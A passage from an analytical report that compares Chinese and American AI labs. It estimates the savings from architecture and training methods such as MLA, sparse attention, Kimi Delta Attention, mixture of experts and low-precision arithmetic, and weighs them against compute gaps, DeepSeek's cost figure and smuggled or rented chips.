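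DeepSeek reduced the cache with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced in its V2 model. The layer stores one compressed list of numbers per token instead of a separate key and value for every head, and rebuilds the keys and values from that list. Kimi K3 uses MLA too. Its compressed list takes up 1,152 bytes, about 42 times less than the ordinary design would store. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a smaller saving for DeepSeek's own models, up to 93.3%, or about 15-fold. The saving depends on which older design MLA is compared with, since in many models the heads already shared some keys and values.

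MLA helps mainly when a finished model generates text, because training processes a whole text at once and does not need the cache. It does not reduce the number of comparisons.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

In September 2025 DeepSeek tested an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, that skips most of the comparisons between tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method. A small component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The attention layer then makes full comparisons with only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

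For this, DeepSeek modified V3.1, which used full attention, instead of training a new model from scratch. It first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which earlier tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens so that it could adapt.

With 128,000 tokens, comparing each one with 2,048 earlier tokens takes about 262 million comparisons, about 31 times fewer than the 8.2 billion needed to compare each with all earlier tokens. With 4,000 tokens, the total drops only from 8.0 million to 6.1 million, because the first 2,048 tokens have too few predecessors for any to be skipped.

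The indexer also uses computation, because it still scores every pair. *IndexCache* (2026) describes it as needing about a tenth of the main attention's computation, but adds that it becomes a significant part of attention's total on long texts. If each rough score takes a tenth of the computation of a full comparison, the rough scores at 128,000 tokens take the same computation as 820 million full comparisons, which is three times the computation for the comparisons that remain after the selection. The saving in attention then falls from 31-fold to about eightfold, and it can't exceed tenfold however long the text is.

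Attention is also only part of a model's computation. The rest of DeepSeek-V3 does about 74 billion operations per token, two for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses. Based on the model's published dimensions, full attention over 128,000 tokens adds an average of about 320 billion operations per token, or four fifths of the total. Over 4,000 tokens, it adds only about 10 billion, or an eighth. The table combines these rough estimates. Actual speed also depends on memory and software.

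| Text length (tokens) | Full comparisons without selection | Full comparisons with selection | Saving in attention, including the indexer | Saving in the whole model's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.0 million | 6.1 million | 1.2-fold | 1.02-fold |
| 128,000 | 8.2 billion | 0.26 billion | 8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 2 billion | 10-fold | 8-fold |

Burke's "order of magnitude" is therefore about right for attention on long texts, but too high for the whole model at 128,000 tokens. A coding agent that reads a large body of code would still benefit a great deal. The estimate doesn't apply to short chats, such as a request for a recipe.

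Osmonbekov reported that Burke also credited sparse attention with better results, but DeepSeek's own tests mostly showed equal ones. V3.2-Exp, which uses sparse attention, scored about the same as V3.1 on standard benchmarks, and voters on Arena rated the two almost equally in November 2025. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on one outside test of reasoning over long texts. DeepSeek presented these results only as evidence that sparse attention does no harm.

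*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how DeepSeek's next models reduce the indexer's work by compressing the text first. Some layers merge every few neighbouring tokens into one entry and select among the entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and compare each new token with all the entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

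### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory by leaving out softmax. Without softmax, a token's output is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all tokens i so far, where q is the token's query and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. This sum equals q multiplied by S, a grid of numbers formed by adding up all the products kᵢvᵢᵀ. The layer can add each new token's product to S, then discard that token's key and value. In K3, S has 128 rows and 128 columns per head, regardless of the text's length.

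A fixed-size memory fills up, so KDA updates it in three steps, as codepointer explains. It first fades the old contents, at a separate rate for each of the memory's 128 rows. It then looks up what the memory returns for the new token's key and removes some or all of it. Finally, it writes in the new value. If the model reads a program that sets x to 5 and later to 7, the 7 can replace the 5 in memory instead of blending with it.

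Even so, the grid can't reliably return an exact token from far back. Moonshot therefore kept full attention, in its MLA form, in 24 of K3's 93 layers and used KDA in the other 69. The caches in those 24 layers still grow with the text, so the memory saving can't exceed 93/24, or about 3.9-fold. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the fixed grids take up more memory than they save.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this combination on a model that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. They compared it with an all-MLA model trained with the same recipe. The combined design scored higher on every task they evaluated, needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Moonshot AI's project page for *Kimi Linear* reports similar speeds for the two designs at 4,000 tokens and a fourfold gain at 128,000,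 which fits the pattern for sparse attention.

This supports Burke's claim about results better than DeepSeek's tests do, because the combined design outscored full attention under the same recipe. But Moonshot ran the comparison itself, on a model less than a fiftieth of K3's size.

Labs can also combine the two methods. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, according to AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

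### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts saves arithmetic on every token, whatever the length of the text. In an ordinary model, each attention layer feeds into a network that processes every token separately, and these networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces these networks with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest.

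For each token, DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 experts and Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384. K3 uses 16 of 896, plus two that process every token. In total, K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters for each token, so it does about a 27th of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all.

That ratio overstates the saving, because a model that used all 2.78 trillion parameters for every token would probably be more capable. Comparing models of equal ability would be fairer, and DeepSeek's test results allow a rough version of that. The base version of V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, and it beat the base version of V3.2, which uses 37 billion, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. But the two models also differ in their attention, optimiser and training data, so the experts can't explain the whole saving.

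The saving is only in the arithmetic needed to train and run a model. The chips still have to hold all the parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 chips.

Having more experts also makes a model harder to train. Without correction, the router sends most tokens to a few experts, and the others stop learning. In V3, DeepSeek corrects this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed amount after every training step. With nearly 900 experts, this correction either overshoots or takes too long, according to codepointer. For K3, Moonshot calculates the size of the correction directly from the router's scores. Much of the Chinese labs' published work similarly makes a known idea work in a larger model.

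### Less precise arithmetic

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit ones, in a format called FP8. The shorter numbers take up half the memory, and Nvidia's chips can multiply them up to twice as fast.

Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately and added up the results at higher precision. It also kept more precise formats for sensitive parts such as attention and the router, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes.

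Before training V3, DeepSeek tested FP8 on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, according to its engineers' paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that FP8 results on two test models stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit results. This is good evidence that FP8 did little harm to learning, but it doesn't measure the time or money saved. The saving must have been less than twofold, because some work stayed at higher precision and chips also spend time moving data.

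V4 and K3 use 4-bit numbers for some of their weights. Both companies introduce this format only after pre-training, so it lowers the cost of running the models but not the cost of pre-training, the largest training stage. DeepSeek notes that current chips don't multiply these numbers any faster, so for now the gain is in memory.

DeepSeek also wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. It ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as good software that does these steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the method does not depend on American hardware.

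### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts a whole grid of weights together. If the proposed change to the grid is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction, Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ. This gives every direction the same strength, so a few strong directions can't dominate what the model learns.

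*Kimi K2* (2025) calls Muon "token-efficient", meaning the model learns more from each training token. *DeepSeek-V4* credits it with faster and more stable training. Neither description quantifies the saving, which would apply only to training. Muon also has drawbacks. DeepSeek's version repeats a series of matrix multiplications ten times for every update, and Moonshot had to add another technique to keep K2's training stable.

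### Attention Residuals

In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. With dozens of layers, each layer's output becomes a small part of the total. Moonshot's *Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. If h₁ is the model's starting representation of a token and fᵢ is the output of layer i, a later layer normally receives h₁ + Σfᵢ. In the new design it receives α₀h₁ + Σαᵢfᵢ, where the weights α add up to one and depend on the content. To save memory, Moonshot groups the layers into about eight blocks and applies the weights to blocks rather than individual layers.

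Moonshot trained models of several sizes with and without the change. The standard design needed 1.25 times as much compute to predict text equally well. In one comparison at equal compute, the change lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 1.714 to 1.692. These experiments were small; DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 20,000 times as much compute as that comparison, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Moonshot also tried the method on a model with 48 billion parameters, and scores improved on every task.

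Another developer has since found similar gains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on a Russian and English model, reports that Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores on several tests rose by three to five points.

A method that saves compute does not always save time. According to Raschka, this one adds about 4% overhead to K3's training and 2% to running it. But *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) found that training ran at 20% to 50% of normal speed without special software, and at 55% to 88% with the researchers' own improved software. The standard design needs 1.25 times the compute for the same result, so the method saves time only if training runs at more than 80% of normal speed. Its benefit therefore depends heavily on how well Moonshot writes software for its chips.

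Moonshot AI claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2, and Attention Residuals account for part of that gain. If they account for a factor of 1.25, the other changes account for a factor of two. Moonshot lists those changes as KDA, the larger pool of experts, and "refined training and data recipes". The 2.5 figure combines gains from design and data, and better data could include answers from other companies' models.

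### Savings in training and in running

The methods differ in where they save compute, and many of the largest measured savings are in running a finished model.

| Method | Effect on training | Effect on running |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Little | Much smaller cache |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Extra training in V3.2, since DeepSeek added it late | Several-fold saving on long texts |
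| Kimi Delta Attention | Some saving on long texts | Up to six times as fast at a million tokens |
| Mixture of experts | Large saving in arithmetic | Large saving in arithmetic, none in memory |
| 8-bit and 4-bit numbers | Less than twofold saving | Less memory |
| Muon | Saving of unstated size | None |
| Attention Residuals | About 1.25-fold saving in compute | Slight extra cost |

Using less compute to run a model also leaves more for reinforcement learning. By the estimate above, sparse attention would allow about three times as many attempts at 128,000 tokens, but hardly any more at 4,000. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million simulated computer environments, and codepointer argues that savings in attention and chip use freed up the compute for this training.

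This makes efficiency a plausible reason for Chinese labs' strength in agent tasks, where K3 did especially well. Efficiency explains less of their progress on short question-and-answer tests, where efficient attention saves almost no compute.

### Is the advantage Chinese?

Many of these methods build on American work. Google researchers introduced the now-standard attention design in 2017 and published a mixture-of-experts language model that year. OpenAI's Sparse Transformers and Google's Routing Transformers skipped comparisons years before DeepSeek did, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both. Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. DeepSeek's engineers acknowledge that Nvidia's software supported FP8 training before DeepSeek used it. Raschka points out that K3's experts work on compressed data in essentially the same way as those in Nvidia's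 Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The work is also international. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, a method by Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, the last two at Nvidia. Yang also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*. *FlyWheel* (2026), a paper on attention software for Google's TPU chips, cites both Gated DeltaNet and *Kimi Linear*.

Chinese labs have still contributed a good deal themselves. DeepSeek developed MLA, Moonshot developed Attention Residuals, and KDA improved on Gated DeltaNet by replacing its single fading rate with separate ones. DeepSeek's engineers say V3 was the first large open model to use FP8 in training.

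Chinese labs have released much of this work publicly. Moonshot released its code for KDA, for communication between experts and for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek released its sparse attention and its communication software. Other developers have adopted the methods quickly. Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and the AliceAI developers reported their results with Attention Residuals eight months after Moonshot published the method. American labs can use these methods too, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* says that "all developers benefit" from such publications.

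A published method can narrow the gap only if Chinese labs benefit from it more than American labs do, for example by adopting it sooner. American labs can use everything Chinese labs publish, along with their own unpublished discoveries. Efficient methods may still have mattered a great deal, because Chinese labs might have fallen further behind without them.

The papers can't show which country's labs are more efficient, because they compare each new design with the lab's own earlier model or with a standard design, never with the unpublished designs of Claude or GPT. American labs may have solved some of the same problems early. Google announced a Gemini model that could read a million tokens in February 2024, about two years before DeepSeek's V4, and it must have had some way to keep the compute for that manageable.

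In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that closed models were improving faster than open ones and that the gap appeared to be widening. It gave three reasons: open models' reliance on standard attention, too little compute after pre-training, and weaker performance as agents. Burke said that American labs also relied on standard attention.

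## How much less compute do Chinese labs have, and can efficiency make up for it?

Where figures exist, Chinese labs have a tenth or less of the compute of the leading American ones. A lab that trails by several months needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same level, because methods have improved in the meantime. That saving makes up for a good part of the compute gap, but probably not all of it.

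### The size of the gap

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed part of their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used those disclosures to find that in one year MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and training, and Z.AI $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 35 times MiniMax's figure and 23 times Z.AI's.

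These two companies may not be typical. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and probably has far more compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, so they don't have to publish accounts. The best figure for DeepSeek comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang said DeepSeek had compute equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, much of it added in the previous two months, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when it reported on it, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

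If Liang's figure is right, the gap is much larger than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Anthropic would then have had about 60 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and OpenAI almost 90 times as much. These totals include the chips that serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

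The gap between the two countries is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10%, including domestically made chips, to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. China also divides its share among more developers. In The Low Down's translation of the transcript, Liang complained that the US has perhaps three companies building foundation models and China has "far too many".

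### How much compute particular models needed

Labs don't put their whole budget into one model, so it also helps to compare individual models. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and in a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By this formula, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

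| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens from DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's "speculative guesstimate" |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens from DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters, assumed tokens |

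People who claim a tenfold compute gap between models of similar ability usually cite Epoch AI's estimates for R1 and o1. For the o1 estimate, Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the model's size or its training data.

Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used to train K3. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimated K3's training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations by assuming 35 trillion tokens, the amount that the food-delivery company Meituan disclosed for its LongCat-2.0 model. The same inputs actually multiply to 2.2 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can check the number of parameters because the weights are public, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the released files that K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Outsiders cannot check the token count, and if K3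 trained on twice as many tokens, it needed twice the compute.

These are modest amounts by American standards. More than 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's research. Ten months later, V4-Pro fell just short of that amount. The same calculation is impossible for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish parameter or token counts for their current models.

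Chinese labs have also increased their compute. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, which DeepSeek released 16 months earlier. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between the countries has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in ability has remained roughly constant. If so, Chinese labs could keep pace without improving their methods any faster than American labs did.

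### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The $5.6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent training V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
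| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. Dividing V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 23% of the H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers, within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume developers typically reach in pre-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for models of this size and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper compute.

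V3 also took much less compute to train than at least one American model. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, and V3 performed as well or better. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 does, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can explain most of the difference. But Meta had chosen a design that needs a lot of compute, and its model was not the best in America, so the comparison is weak evidence of how efficient OpenAI or Anthropic was at the time.

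DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and experiments. These usually cost more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute, 12.3% of Z.AI's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If DeepSeek's share was between Z.AI's and MiniMax's, the compute behind V3 cost about $25 million to $45 million. Salaries would be extra. It is therefore a mistake to compare $5.6 million with an American lab's yearly budget, though DeepSeek didn't make that comparison in its report.

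The NSA, CISA and FBI object instead that the figure leaves out the "true cost" of the distilled data. If they mean the price DeepSeek paid for the answers, the omission is probably small. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. At $50 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5, those tokens would cost $200,000, or less than 4% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek would have had to buy far more to raise the figure substantially.

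The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data itself. According to the unverified transcript, Liang told investors that high-quality human annotation costs as much in China as in the US, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. Strong answers from another company's model could replace some of that work. But the cost of V3's pre-training, which is 96% of the $5.6 million, would be the same either way.

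### Can labs with less compute invent faster?

A new method narrows the gap only if it favours the labs with less compute. If it makes both sides twice as efficient, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. Epoch AI applies this test to inventing better methods and to copying methods from others, the two ways a lab could make up for scarce compute without using another lab's outputs.

Burke's argument that scarcity encourages invention has some support. A lab with few chips risks less when it tries an untested design, because its training runs are smaller and a failure wastes less compute. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum that the lack of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", as Fortune (2026) reported. Liang said that the Americans don't develop the ability to control costs because they don't have to.

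Epoch AI gives three reasons why scarce compute might hold labs back more than it helps them. First, testing an idea takes compute, especially testing whether it still works in a large model. Second, some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save a larger share of compute as training runs grow, so they favour labs that can do large runs. Third, richer labs can hire more of the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

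However, Liang said that free exploration of new ideas needs very few chips. Research could still need a lot of compute overall, because an idea may take few chips to find but many to prove at full size. For example, DeepSeek tried 8-bit training on smaller models before V3.

Moonshot claims that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold from K2 to K3. K2 came out in July 2025, according to mtslive's *7/16*, so the gain took about a year. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency across the field doubles every six to 12 months, according to Longterm Wiki, which is a two- to fourfold gain each year. By this rough comparison, Moonshot's claimed gain is in the lower half of the normal range.

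This is only one company over one year, and the two rates may not measure the same thing. But Moonshot's yearly gain doesn't stand out, as it should if scarcity had made the company unusually inventive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly describes Chinese labs as "likely slightly more efficient out of necessity", but a slight advantage would not offset a tenfold gap in compute.

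### Can they copy ideas cheaply?

Copying ideas looks more promising, because the leader has already run the experiments that failed. OpenAI used about 90% of its research and training compute in 2024 on work other than the final training runs of released models, and much of that went to finding out what works. A follower that already knew what works could in theory skip most of this and match the results with about a tenth of the compute.

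Sometimes even a hint of how a system works is enough for others to build a similar one. In 2021, a team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind published the details. Their system scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of o1, some with a fraction of its compute.

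Epoch AI still doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A follower needs time to work out which details matter, then perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader continues to improve. American labs can also copy Chinese ones. Epoch AI cites economic research in which a 10% rise in other firms' research spending on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI admits that this isn't directly comparable to compute. The research shows that companies benefit from each other's work, but not how much a lab could cut its training costs.

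Denain and Wu tried to test the argument with spending data. If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share was higher, at 22.6%, and Z.AI's was barely higher, at 12.3%. But MiniMax's figure includes its video model, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's final training runs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The test is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

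The share of spending that goes to final runs may also be the wrong test, because a follower that saves on old experiments can spend the money on new ones and end up with a share like OpenAI's. The absolute amounts are more informative. MiniMax and Z.AI together spent less than a tenth of OpenAI's budget for research and training, yet produced competitive models. They can't have repeated most of OpenAI's experiments on that budget. They must have learned from others' results, saved compute in some other way, or settled for being some months behind.

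Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. K3 arrived three months later and shortened the lag. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this strong for at least another six months, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). One release doesn't refute a multi-year forecast, but it suggests that people who looked mainly at compute underestimated how far a lab could get by other means.

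### How much a follower saves by being late

A lab that reaches a given level of ability after the leader needs less compute to get there, even if it invents nothing and copies no outputs, because researchers publish better methods every month and all labs can use them. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every T months, a lab that arrives L months after the leader needs 2^(L/T) times less compute than the leader did.

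If general progress halves the compute needed every six to 12 months, as estimated, it would reduce that compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2 over a six-month lag and 1.6 to 2.5 over an eight-month lag. A tenfold reduction from general progress alone would take 20 to 40 months. The estimate is second-hand and covers a wide range, but even its fastest rate falls far short of a tenfold reduction in eight months.

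A second benefit of being late is that the leader had fewer chips when it built the model that the follower now matches. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it had half as much six months earlier. A Chinese lab that is six months behind and has a tenth of OpenAI's current compute therefore has a fifth of what OpenAI had when it built a model of the same standard.

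The table combines the two effects for a lab with a tenth of the leader's current compute.

| Lag in months | Leader's compute was smaller by | Better methods save | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6-fold | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| 6 | 2-fold | 1.4- to 2-fold | 2.5- to 3.5-fold |
| 8 | 2.5-fold | 1.6- to 2.5-fold | 1.6- to 2.5-fold |

If the leader and the follower used the same methods and nothing else helped the follower, a tenfold gap in compute would put the follower ten to 13 months behind. Most estimates put the Chinese labs four to eight months behind. General progress and the growth of American budgets therefore explain much of how the Chinese labs stay this close with less compute, but something else must make up for a factor of about two to five in compute. Possible explanations are better engineering, training on the outputs of American models, undisclosed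 compute, and tuning for benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

These numbers are based on each lab's total compute, which is only a rough guide to how much it uses for each model because the leader also serves far more customers. They also depend on the assumption that a follower can use every new method immediately, but American labs keep many of their methods secret. If some of the progress comes from secret methods, the follower's compute needs fall by less and the remaining gap is larger.

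The comparison between R1 and o1 leaves more to explain. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and better methods would be expected to cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 in that time. Growth in OpenAI's budget can't explain any of the difference, because the estimate is for o1 itself. That leaves a factor of six to eight out of the tenfold difference. But R1 was slightly weaker than o1, and OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed, or less than Epoch AI guessed.

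DeepSeek's position would be even harder to explain if it really had a sixtieth of Anthropic's compute. Even after allowing for an eight-month lag, a 10- to 15-fold gap would remain. Either the leaked figure is too low, or total compute is a poor guide to what a lab can build.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Chinese labs may have more chips than they admit. If so, the compute gap would be smaller than it appears, and efficiency and copying would account for less of their progress.

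Hidden chips wouldn't change the compute estimates for particular models, which are calculated from parameters and tokens. DeepSeek also didn't need hidden chips for V4-Pro's final training run. If each chip worked as fast as in V3's training, the run took about 7.9 million chip-hours. At that rate, 5,000 chips, a quarter of the fleet Liang described, could finish it in 66 days. Extra chips would matter more for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

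Smuggling is the best-documented source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and the other on sales in the Chinese grey market.

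Two cases supply most of the evidence for the first estimate. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia listed only about 86,000 at its sites. Neither case has established a total, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Known allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest of the 660,000 depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

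Other evidence supports this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, contradicted him, Quartz reported. Nvidia has an interest in denying diversion, which could bring tighter controls on its sales, and the later Supermicro charges make its denial hard to accept.

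The evidence rarely shows which labs ended up with the chips. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* mentions reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms trained models on smuggled chips, but this is weak evidence because it is a second-hand remark on an investment firm's website. DeepSeek says in its own paper that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

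Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which US rules generally permit. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they reach through partners abroad. The amount of compute they rent is almost unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling rather than a realistic estimate, since it exceeds the 6.1 million that the five largest American labs together used at the end of 2025.

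Chinese-made chips add less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because US controls limit its access to manufacturing equipment and memory. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

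Labs can nevertheless train large models on such chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham found this plausible and estimated that the run took about 33 days and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more compute than V4-Pro took. LongCat-2.0 is competent but well below the frontier. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip, does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training, but of only three to five in running a finished model. A lab can therefore save its Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei chips to serve customers and to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Cunningham estimates is enough to serve its current customers.

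ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services. Epoch AI's figures imply that China legally bought or domestically produced only about 1.2 million. Smuggling and renting may therefore have roughly doubled China's compute. For a lab that received a proportional share of the extra compute, this doubling would cover most of the compute gap that remains after accounting for an eight-month lag, or about half of the gap that remains after accounting for a four-month lag.

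Hidden chips explain much less for MiniMax and Z.AI, because their disclosed figures measure what they paid for compute. That includes rented chips, wherever the chips were and however the owner got them. MiniMax rents all its research compute. Z.AI also owns some equipment that its figure leaves out, but its disclosures suggest that it relies mainly on rented compute. Both companies built competitive models on genuinely small budgets.

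## Do Chinese models use fewer tokens and cost less to run?

Chinese models do not generally use fewer tokens than American ones. Most of them cost less per token, and DeepSeek's models cost far less per finished task. But since July 2026, American models have matched or undercut the cost of Z.AI's and Moonshot's models at the same level of ability.

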